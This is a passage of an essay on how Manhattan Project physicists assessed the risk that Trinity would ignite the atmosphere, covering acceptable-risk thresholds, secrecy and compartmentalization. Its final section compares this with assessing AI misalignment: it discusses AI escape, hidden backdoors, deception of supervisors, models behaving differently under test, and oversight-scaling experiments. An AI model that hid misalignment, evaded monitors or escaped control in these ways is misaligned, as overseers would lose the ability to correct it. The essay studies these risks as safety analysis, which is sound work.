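That comparison leaves out everyone who would never have been born. AI Impacts uses estimates of between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴ future people, which raises the expected loss to between 30 million and 3 × 10⁴⁸ lives. That range is too wide to help much in choosing a threshold, but it shows that the answer depends far more on whether future people count than on whether Compton's figure should have been three in a million or one in a million.

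### Kent's stricter limits

Scientists have rarely said in advance how small a risk of destroying the world would have to be to be acceptable. Kent took up the question after a dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In 1999 some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth's matter into more of its own kind.

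Two groups of physicists replied that comparable collisions already happen in nature. High-energy particles from space have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One group, led by Arnon Dar, applied similar reasoning to stars to put the chance of disaster below two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this limit "safe and stringent".

Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, so he did not see how the limit alone could be reassuring. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the group with Dar, called it "absurd" to multiply the two numbers. The other group had first called a limit as weak as one in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent criticized it.

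(The physicists were not saying that 120 people would die on average. They had calculated a ceiling on the risk, and they believed for theoretical reasons that the true risk was zero. Kent's point was that a ceiling is reassuring by itself only if people would still go ahead knowing that the risk was that high.)

Kent looked for a better standard in British rules on nuclear waste, which he read as ruling out more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. The world's population is more than a billion times larger than five, so a consistent limit for a global disaster would be more than a billion times lower, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year (one in a million billion).

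He then considered future generations. If the population stays at 10 billion, each person lives for a hundred years, and humanity lasts another billion years, 10¹⁷ people are still to come. Counting them makes the loss 10 million times greater and lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year.

Compton's supposed threshold is 3 billion times higher than the more lenient of Kent's limits. The two are not quite comparable, because Compton was considering a weapon in a world war and Kent a physics experiment in peacetime. Kent concedes that it is partly fair to object that his limits ignore benefits, but he replies that large benefits can at most make a risk worth taking, not negligible.

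Some physicists favoured a more lenient standard, which was to accept an artificial risk if it was smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent puts that natural risk at between one in a billion and one in 100 million per year. A risk of three in a million is too high by that standard too, since it equals 300 to 3,000 years of asteroid risk. Kent doesn't accept the standard, because a factory could not excuse killing people by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

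Kent's own limits have a different problem, because theoretical arguments can hardly ever meet them. If a safety argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed would have to be below one in a trillion to keep the overall risk under 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody could have shown that about Trinity in 1945, and probably nobody could show it now about most new experiments. Kent knew how demanding this is. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he wrote that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the danger is global.

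One objection to such a strict standard is that it would forbid everything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection under its usual name, "Pascal's mugging". If a tiny probability of a huge disaster is enough to stop a project, anyone can stop any project by describing a huge enough disaster. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody can suggest how it would, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Teller, however, had a plausible mechanism for the disaster he raised.

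A possible mechanism for catastrophe justifies an investigation, but not an endless one. Kent suggested that more research and cautious preliminary experiments could have tightened the limits on the estimated risk from RHIC before the full experiment. The equivalent for Trinity would have been to measure nitrogen fusion first, which would have delayed the bomb for years to remove a doubt that was already very small.

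On the physics alone, the decision to go ahead was defensible by any standard that allows a major wartime benefit to outweigh a tiny risk, but not by Kent's standard.

### Who could accept the risk?

Compton's willingness to accept some risk made most sense when the alternative was a German bomb. By July 16, 1945, Germany had been out of the war for nearly ten weeks. Ending the war with Japan sooner could still save many lives, but Japan was not about to build a bomb. There is no sign that anyone reconsidered how much risk was acceptable once the original reason for accepting it no longer applied.

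It is also unclear whether anyone with political authority ever accepted the risk. Daniel Ellsberg claimed in *The Doomsday Machine* that the scientists had not told civilian leaders about the danger. The evidence is thin. AI Impacts quotes one scientist complaining that the matter "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", where officials kept noticing it and sending the question back down.

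If that memory is accurate, people other than physicists knew about the danger. But that would not establish whether the document reached President Roosevelt, President Truman or the secretary of war. James Conant certainly knew, and he was a senior civilian, but he was also a scientist helping to run the project. If Ellsberg is right, the two presidents heard less about the danger than Hitler did, since Speer says he told Hitler that German physicists were uncertain about it.

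A president could not have checked the physics, but he could have asked how sure the physicists were, whether anyone disagreed, and what the consequences of a delay would be. He could also have decided how much risk the war justified, a political judgment that expertise in nuclear physics does not qualify anyone to make. Kent makes a similar complaint about RHIC. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits on risk before an experiment was considered for approval, and he wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

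Biologists came closer to this in the 1970s, when some of them feared that combining DNA from different organisms might create dangerous germs. According to AI Impacts, a committee asked researchers in 1974 to halt certain experiments, and they complied. The following year scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, with 12 journalists present, and agreed to let most of the work resume under strict rules. The biologists were still largely regulating themselves, and they may have invited the journalists mainly to avoid accusations of a cover-up. But unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they had no wartime enemy and no weapon to hide, so they could stop work and argue in front of journalists.

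Häggström thinks that even a president's approval would not be enough. Writing about the release of advanced AI systems, with Trinity as the precedent, he calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone alive today amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. He relies more on the claims that the people creating a risk must show beforehand that it is small and that they need the public's consent.

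Häggström gives the Manhattan Project's physicists too little credit for reaching a reasoned conclusion before the test, but they did not show it to anyone outside the project who might have disagreed.

The project had no public consent at all, and no secret project could. Häggström's standard for consent calls for elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even such an election would have consulted only Americans in 1945, although the test would have put everyone else at equal risk. The people of the Marshall Islands, who had no vote in the United States, were later exposed to fallout from American nuclear tests. Wellerstein objects to those who call that exposure a necessary sacrifice without asking the islanders.

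Häggström also warns that acceptable risks add up. His example is the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said he might accept a 2% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. If each new AI system carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 of them. This warning applies more to a series of ever larger bombs, each relying on an argument that nobody has tested at that size, than to repeated tests of the same bomb.

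The strongest defence of the physicists is that holding back would not have made the world safe. Ord observes that if Teller had been right, a German test could have caused the disaster as easily as an American one. He also describes a general problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each take a risky step alone, the group with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them, even if the others all think the step is too dangerous.

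Several countries had bomb programmes during the war. If the Berkeley group had found a real danger, the Americans would have had to cancel their own test and also convince their rivals, including Germany, that the danger was real. They could not have done that without revealing what they were trying to build.

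## What made a sound assessment possible inside a secret project?

The physicists got the answer right mainly because they had a reliable theory, could argue about the danger with access to all the relevant facts, and worked closely with people who could act. They probably needed all three. It also helped that the question was narrow, that answering it did not delay the bomb, and that they too would have died if the danger had been real.

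The Manhattan Project handled several other dangers and decisions less well than atmospheric ignition, sometimes with the same people in charge. Comparing those cases with the work on ignition is the best available test of which conditions mattered, though there are too few cases for a strict test.

### A question that existing theory could answer

Most of what the physicists needed to answer Teller's question came from open science. George Gamow and others had published the theory of tunnelling in 1928, and Bethe and Walter Heitler the standard theory of how fast-moving electrons radiate in 1934. By 1942, physicists in several countries had been testing and criticizing this work for years. Only the last step, applying it to the heat of a bomb, was secret. A team that also had to develop the theory in secret would have had many more chances to make mistakes.

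Secret estimates were much less reliable where theory gave less help. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and would explode with the force of about 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons, and Ord considers the estimate close enough for planning. The committee could use physics to estimate the explosion roughly, but not to estimate the cost of building an industry that had never existed. It thought that a factory able to supply ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

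Even the nuclear estimates sometimes understated the danger. Snell and Weinberg (1964), in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor*, recall that the physicists overestimated how much uranium the reactor needed for a chain reaction. In November 1943 the reactor was ready to start before its directors had arrived, and a colleague had to wake them at four in the morning. The mistake was harmless because the crew was adding uranium gradually. Nobody could approach atmospheric ignition gradually, so the physicists needed, and had, a theory that could set an upper limit on the danger.

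The narrowness of the question made the work quicker but was probably not essential. Los Alamos also dealt successfully with a much messier problem, the storage of uranium at Oak Ridge, once the right people knew about it.

### The danger nobody at Oak Ridge could see

Under Groves, the project's normal rule was that each person "should know everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes his explanation that the rule protected secrets and made people more efficient by keeping them at their own tasks. The regulations required managers to divide employees into small teams and forbade the teams to discuss one another's work.

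This rule nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium. Richard Feynman gave the best-known account in *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk from about thirty years later. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of enriched uranium wrong, so Emilio Segrè, who led a group at Los Alamos, asked to go and see why. The Army at first refused, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information at Los Alamos. When Segrè got there, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said yes.

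The Army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and assumed that the plant was safe as long as it never held that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. By modern figures, a bare metal sphere of uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, while less than one kilogram can be enough in water. An accident could have killed everyone nearby with a burst of radiation, though it would not have been an atomic explosion.

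According to Feynman, the Army first complained that Segrè had upset the staff. Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much uranium the plant could safely store, then sent Feynman, who was in his twenties, to explain the results. Feynman found further dangers, including large stacks of boxes on opposite sides of the same wall. The remedies were to spread the boxes out and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

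An officer told Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman answered that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless he could explain the physics. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and let him explain. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

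Feynman was a practised storyteller and is the hero of this story, so he may have embellished some of the details. But it is easy to believe that the people handling the tanks didn't know about slow neutrons and that nobody who did had seen the tanks.

Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, thought compartmentalization had done similar damage throughout the project. After the war, he told a congressional committee that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because scientists could not put two and two together when "the two two's were in a different compartment". His figure is a guess by someone who hated the rule, but his description of the problem fits Oak Ridge.

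The Berkeley group was in a much better position. It met in July 1942, two months before Groves took charge. The civilian agency then running the work also required compartmentalization, but Oppenheimer had invited his guests to think about the whole bomb. Between them, they knew how hot the explosion would be, how nuclei react and how hot matter cools, so when Teller raised the danger, they could check it themselves.

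### How open was Los Alamos?

Accounts differ on how much of this freedom Oppenheimer preserved at Los Alamos. According to *Inspiration from the Past* (2003), a memoir by a scientist who arrived in 1947, Oppenheimer insisted on having no security barriers inside the laboratory, so that every staff member counted as needing to know, and Groves gave in.

The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes more of a compromise and is probably the better guide, because it draws on detailed histories of the wartime laboratory. By June 1943, Oppenheimer had arranged for people to read secret documents if it would help their work. Nobody regulated conversation, although he urged everyone to think before speaking. The laboratory also held a colloquium, which soon became weekly, where scientists discussed technical problems across the whole project.

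Groves complained that the colloquium revealed too much. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos needed this information.

Oppenheimer could bargain because Groves needed scientists who were free to refuse. Groves had planned to make them Army officers. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, whom Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, objected that a military setting was bad for research. Groves and James Conant then had to promise in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. Most Oak Ridge workers didn't know what they were making and had no comparable leverage.

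The strict rule made some sense from Groves's position. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many parts of an enormous project. Most of those parts were factories, where a worker could usually do a job well without knowing its purpose.

Withholding the purpose of a task worked badly for people who had to notice mistakes. At Los Alamos, Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who were running bomb calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. They also invented a way to correct an error without starting the whole calculation again.

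The lecture doesn't deserve all the credit Feynman gives it. The group had also lost a supervisor who was distracted by his machines, and it had begun to run several problems at once. But the lecture probably helped, because people who know that a number stands for the pressure inside a bomb are more likely to notice when it looks wrong.

Openness also made spying easier. Two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Fuchs was in the theoretical division and worked on many parts of the design, which Groves's rule was meant to prevent. The restrictions Groves kept were not very effective either, since David Greenglass, a machinist who would not have been allowed into the colloquium, was also a spy.

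### Being free to check is not the same as checking

Good physicists were free to disagree about ignition, which was essential at the beginning. Teller's first assumptions made the danger look real, and Bethe had to show him why it was not. If Teller had been working alone, or if secrecy rules had kept Bethe from seeing his work, the project might have spent months on a false alarm. If the danger had been real, the same isolation could have led the project to believe wrongly that it was safe.

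People who are allowed to disagree may still not do so. Bethe liked to test his ideas on Feynman, who would tell him he was crazy, and Bethe would then explain why he wasn't. Niels Bohr, the famous Danish physicist, had more trouble finding critics. According to Feynman, the senior scientists agreed with everything Bohr said, so Bohr began consulting Feynman before meeting with them.

The probable mistake about the electrons' temperature survived until 1946, though many people at Los Alamos could have found it. There is no sign that anyone outside a small circle went through the calculation. Others may have lacked the time, or they may have deferred to Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, who had already said that the air was safe.

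Segrè asked whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In the Nuclear Museum's *Emilio Segrè's Interview*, recorded in 1983, he said the physicists had assured him it would not and told him what they had done. He understood that they had worked out the energy of every reaction they could think of. He was still afraid at Trinity because "they can always make a slip".

Segrè was also worried about surprises. He was in Fermi's group in Rome in 1934 when it unexpectedly discovered how effective slow neutrons were at causing nuclear reactions. The same effect made the tanks at Oak Ridge dangerous. He got an answer to his question, which few people at other sites could have done, but he took it on trust instead of checking it.

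### Who never saw the argument?

Outside Los Alamos, even senior people could be cut off from the reasoning. If Bethe was right that Compton never saw the calculations, a June 1943 agreement between Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer may help explain why. It named the people in Chicago and Los Alamos who could exchange information, listed the subjects they could discuss, and forbade discussion of military weapons. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. This agreement would have made it hard to send Compton a paper on what a bomb might do to the air, even though he had helped write the rules.

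Compton was not enthusiastic about such restrictions, and in December 1942 he had suggested letting more responsible people work free of compartmentalization. Edward Condon, another physicist, resigned from Los Alamos after a month, saying that working under the policy was like doing an extremely difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back".

Nobody outside the project reviewed the argument. In February 1944, three leaders of the House of Representatives were told about the bomb because the project needed at least $600 million for the next financial year. The National Counterintelligence Center's account of the meeting covers the project's cost, scientific background, destructive power and place in Allied strategy, but doesn't mention atmospheric ignition. The three leaders promised to help get the money, and most of Congress remained unaware of the project.

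Few members of Congress could have judged the physics. But able physicists worked outside the project, and writing a summary for a few of them would have meant stating every assumption.

### Getting a warning to someone who could act

When Teller raised the danger, no official stood between him and Oppenheimer who could file the warning away.

Britain sent the MAUD report to the United States, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Ord puts the delay at five months. A Soviet spy in London had sent Moscow a summary in September 1941, so Soviet officials may have learned of the findings slightly before the American scientists did.

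The MAUD report was encouraging for anyone who wanted a bomb, but it was still held up on its way to the American physicists. One cautious or inattentive person was enough to stop it, because secrecy left no other way for the results to reach them. Before the war, they could have read the same results in a journal.

The person who raises an alarm does not have to be senior. Feynman was one of the least important scientists at Los Alamos, but he got his way at Oak Ridge because Oppenheimer had told him exactly what to say if the managers resisted. Teller's standing probably helped him get a hearing in 1942, but a direct route to somebody with authority was essential.

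### When the answer was expensive

Bethe made his estimate quickly, and the result allowed the project to continue. More than anything else, this makes the project's handling of the risk look good, because nobody knows what its leaders would have done if the answer had meant delaying or stopping the work.

They did accept one piece of bad news that forced them to abandon a major bomb design. In 1944, Segrè's group found that plutonium made in a reactor contained a form that split spontaneously. It gave off so many neutrons that the planned bomb, which fired one piece of plutonium at another like a gun, would have fizzled. Segrè said the discovery "killed half of the project". Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, a much harder design that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

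Ignoring Segrè would have left the project with a bomb that did not work, and everyone would have died if it had ignored a real danger of ignition. The leaders needed to know the truth in both cases, so they would probably have listened to a warning that the air could ignite, however much it disrupted their plans.

They were less willing to spend time and effort on extra certainty once the answer looked reassuring. Nobody delayed the test to measure how readily nitrogen fuses. The project did not need a quick, easy answer to take the danger seriously, but having one may have determined how thoroughly it checked.

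### When other people would bear the harm

The leaders' own interests did less to protect people living near the test site. In 1945 two Los Alamos theorists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, calculated that the Trinity explosion could drop dangerous radioactive dust on land downwind. Hirschfelder later recalled that few colleagues believed them, though nobody dared to ignore the possibility. James Nolan, a doctor at the laboratory, took a radiation safety plan to Groves, who accused him of sounding like a sensational newspaper.

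Groves worried about leaks because a large evacuation would have attracted attention. He eventually accepted a plan with radiation monitors and soldiers ready to evacuate people, but nobody warned the residents beforehand. Dust fell on ranches, and the monitors later found a family living in a heavily contaminated area they had thought was uninhabited. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, recommended that any future site have no inhabitants within 150 miles.

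Fallout was also harder to calculate than ignition, because it depended on the wind and on how much soil the explosion lifted. But the physicists knew enough to see a serious danger. Protecting the residents would have put secrecy at risk, and the people making the decision did not live downwind.

Sharing the danger helps, but it does not by itself make people careful. Louis Slotin, who woke the reactor's directors in 1943, knew as much about chain reactions as almost anyone. In May 1946 he was showing colleagues at Los Alamos how close a plutonium core could be brought to a chain reaction, using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell. The screwdriver slipped, and he died of radiation sickness nine days later. A similar experiment had killed Harry Daghlian the previous September. Slotin had done the demonstration many times, and it had become routine. By contrast, nobody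 had a chance to get used to the danger of ignition before Trinity.

### Questions the scientists were not supposed to ask

The scientists had much less success influencing how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck at the Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would encourage a nuclear arms race, and called for a demonstration first. That month the officials overseeing the bomb's use asked Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. The four reluctantly concluded that it could not.

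Szilard then organized a petition to President Truman, dated July 17, the day after Trinity. He and 69 others asked that the United States not use the bomb unless Japan first heard the full surrender terms and refused them. Truman never saw the petition. Ord writes that it got no further than James Byrnes, the secretary of state, but according to other histories it stayed in Groves's office until August. By Ord's account, the main result was that Groves acted against Szilard and fired many of the signers.

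Neither episode proves that the government judged the question badly. Oppenheimer and Compton had taken the ignition warning seriously in 1942, and in 1945 they considered a demonstration and advised against it. That decision depended on guesses about Japanese and Soviet leaders, and on how to weigh lives now against a possible arms race later, which no calculation could have settled. The petition is the clearer failure, because its arguments never reached the person it was meant for.

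In 1941 Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. British scientists did advise on how to use the weapon. Ord thinks the American rule was a serious mistake because much of the best early thinking about nuclear weapons came from scientists.

Ignition was a technical question, so the physicists could work on it without breaking this rule. How much remaining risk to accept was a policy question, which they were not supposed to raise. This may be why nobody seems to have reconsidered how much risk was acceptable after Germany surrendered.

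### Would a second team or a red team have helped?

Ord suggests two precautions that the project could have taken without giving up secrecy. A second group of atomic scientists could have analysed the danger independently, to see whether they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons. The project could also have assigned a "red team" to make the best possible case against going ahead.

A second team would have had a good chance of catching the mistake about the electrons. If its safety factor had been far below the first group's, somebody would have had to explain the difference. The conclusion would have stayed the same, but the physicists would have gone into the test knowing that one of their arguments was much weaker than it had seemed. They might then have more closely examined the other argument, which depended on the limited size and heat of the bomb.

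The team need not have been large. Ord notes that first-rate scientists were the one resource the project could not simply buy more of, but Konopinski's work seems to have occupied very few people. The British scientists who joined Los Alamos from late 1943 would have been a natural choice. They had already corrected one American mistake about the bomb, and they included Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped to start the British programme.

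Two secret programmes compared safety assessments after the war. A former member of the American Reactor Safeguard Committee recalls on Web of Stories that his group met its British counterpart and found that they had reached similar conclusions about how much damage a runaway reactor could do. This agreement is useful, but the groups were connected through Los Alamos. Teller and Feynman, who had both worked there, sat on the American committee, and most of the British scientists from Los Alamos had returned home.

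A second team studying ignition would have had the same limitation. It would have been good at catching careless mistakes but poor at finding anything the whole profession had missed.

A red team might have been slightly better at imagining unknown ways for the air to burn, because that would have been its job. But it would have been most useful on the question that the policy rule discouraged. Ord says it could have argued that even a small remaining chance of ignition was too great. With Germany out of the race, it could also have asked what the world would lose by delaying the test to get better measurements.

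The organizers would have had to answer in writing, which would have given Compton and Conant something to read.

But a red team would have needed protection from Groves, who fired people for signing a polite petition even after the bomb had worked. Someone above him would have had to guarantee that scientists could keep their jobs if they argued against holding the test.

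## Does assessing AI misalignment meet the same conditions?

Assessing misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, meets only some of the conditions that helped the Manhattan Project's physicists. No theory sets an upper limit on the danger. The system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers have to repeat the assessment for each stronger system, and an alarming result would delay their work and cost them money. But AI systems can fail in small ways first, which gives developers an advantage that the physicists lacked.

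Most of the misbehaviour developers find is mild. The comparison with atmospheric ignition concerns the extreme case, in which a system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe.

### No accepted equation

Bethe and Konopinski worked from published equations that other physicists had tested. AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, as AI Impacts points out, and no theory of intelligence is as well established as nuclear physics. They also lack direct evidence, because nobody has yet dealt with a system more capable than all humans.

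Estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several in September 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. An Anthropic researcher quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gave a figure above 10%. Two self-described optimists cited by AI Impacts put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%.

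Some of this spread comes from differing definitions of "catastrophe", which can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. But definitions can hardly explain all of the gap between 1% and 99.99%, which differ by a factor of about a million when expressed as odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

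Bethe could quickly convince Teller because they accepted the same equations and disagreed only about the inputs. No calculation that LeCun or Yampolskiy could show the other would settle their disagreement.

Some relevant theory does exist. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method with formal guarantees for supervising an AI system while it works, and cites other researchers' proofs about supervision through debate. These results are useful, but each guarantee depends on its assumptions. The method draws on conformal prediction, a statistical technique whose standard form guarantees an error rate only if new cases resemble the old ones. Cases involving a much more capable system might not resemble the old ones at all. In Ord and colleagues' formula, a proof can make the risk very small if the argument is sound, but it can't show that the argument applies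 to the system in question.

### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to connect AI with the ignition story. It defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, named after the risk that Arthur Compton supposedly accepted before Trinity. The paper calls that story apocryphal and gives his figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the three in a million in Pearl Buck's article.

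Engels and colleagues measured how well language models supervise other language models in four games. They worked out how to turn such results into a probability, but did not estimate the constant itself. In each game, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading supervision. The table's last column gives their estimate of how often supervision would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the first Guard on a scale of general ability.

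| Game | The Houdini's aim | The Guard's aim | Estimated success of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Remain hidden as the one killer among six players | Identify the killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Judge which answer is correct | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a working program | Spot the malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

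They reached these figures in three steps:

1. They had models play each other and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. A Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)). Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.
2. They compared each model's rating in the game with its general ability. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Lines fitted to these points show how quickly skill at guarding or escaping grows as models improve.
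3. They used the lines to predict what would happen with a wider gap between Guard and Houdini. A trusted model might supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the probabilities of success and looked for the number of steps that gave the best result.

If the games were realistic enough, one minus that final probability would be the Compton constant.

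Because the chances of success at each step multiply, a chain of supervisors helps only if supervising is easier than escaping when both sides have equal general ability. Suppose that a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, and that game skill rises point for point with general ability. Supervising a Houdini 400 points stronger in a single step then succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage in the game at equal general ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58% of the time.

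These inputs are measurements, but of a different kind from a cross section. Nitrogen's cross section is a property of nitrogen itself, so a value from an accelerator in Indiana or Tennessee also applies to the air over New Mexico. An Elo rating depends on the opponents, the rules and the instructions the players received, so different instructions could produce a different rating for the same model.

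The games also measure something different from the event people fear. In Wargames, the escapes were fictional. The Houdini and the Guard each submitted a list of actions, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated what happened and decided after five rounds whether the Houdini had escaped. Stronger Houdinis did no better than weaker ones. Engels and colleagues suggest that this may be because they all tried similar strategies, but the narrator also repeated itself. In 12% of the games, it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, as the person the AI was trying to manipulate.

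The errors also have no known direction, unlike those in a bounding argument. Real malicious code can be spread over many files and is harder to find than the short examples in Backdoor Code, so that estimate may be too optimistic. Plotting an escape in a story is easier than carrying one out, so the Wargames estimate may be too pessimistic. The physicists could take 2 barns as a ceiling on the cross-section because nuclei have a limited size. Engels and colleagues had no such ceiling, and for these projections they assumed that skill would keep following the fitted lines.

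The 51.7% for Debate is also less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They note that they told models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and they call the work a first small step. The paper is mainly useful for showing which quantities someone would need to measure. The name "Compton constant" is a little unfortunate, because it suggests a fixed fact of nature and because the Manhattan Project never calculated a probability of ignition.

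### An argument that expires

AI companies currently argue for safety by combining test results with judgment. The best case to set beside LA-602 is the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5, another model called "Model 2", and some weaker ones. Anthropic makes eight claims in that section, and three of them have rough counterparts in the 1946 report:

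- Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. If they are as limited as they appear, they could not cause a catastrophe even if they were misaligned, just as Trinity was too small to ignite the air.
- It argues that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This comes closest to LA-602's argument that losses exceed gains, because it concerns whether the dangerous process exists at all.
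- It argues that its list of possible threats is sufficient. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not go quite that far, and left room for a "less simple mode of burning".

Anthropic supports the second claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, exercises in which people deliberately designed training to go wrong, the details of how it trained the new models, and tests of the models themselves. It judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each kind of evidence alone, and "very unlikely" overall. Combining them is reasonable if the four are at least partly independent. But if the tests cannot detect a well-hidden fault, both the earlier models and the new ones may have clean records only because the tests missed it.

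LA-602 assumed the worst about nitrogen and still found that the reaction would die out. A similar bounding argument for AI would assume that a model was already thoroughly misaligned and show that it still could not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic considers this case but concludes only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk from its models was low in July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

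The AI argument therefore resembles the weaker half of LA-602, the argument from the size of the bomb, which holds only until somebody builds a bigger one. For ignition, the margin was large enough that this never became a problem. The Tsar Bomba was about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, yet it would have fallen short by a factor of more than 500 even if all its energy had gone into heating the air. Because the physicists could state the margin in kilograms of uranium, anyone could work out how much larger bombs could safely get. Nobody can say by what factor Claude Mythos 5 falls short of being able to cause a catastrophe, or how many more generations of models it will take before one could.

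The margin already shows signs of shrinking for a related danger, that AI will greatly speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

LA-602's other argument, that hot air always loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, did not depend on the bomb. The equivalent for AI would be a good reason to expect that models trained in a certain way will stay aligned, or at least controllable, however capable they become. No company has such an argument. The alignment evidence in Anthropic's report is about particular models, and METR did not think it was strong enough to support the conclusion even for those.

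Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk if there were one. Weaver and Wood's calculation, by contrast, could produce an alarming result, as it did for their imaginary ocean. If an assessment might have found the models safe whether the risk was low or high, it is much weaker evidence of safety, even when its conclusion is correct.

METR has made this kind of criticism before. In May 2026, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research in an earlier risk report but found the argument for it inadequate. In March, reviewing a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is evidence from survival, like the evidence from Trinity, but it is better because people use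 a public model a vast number of times and would notice many lesser failures. It provides little evidence about a model that would misbehave only when it had a good chance of succeeding.

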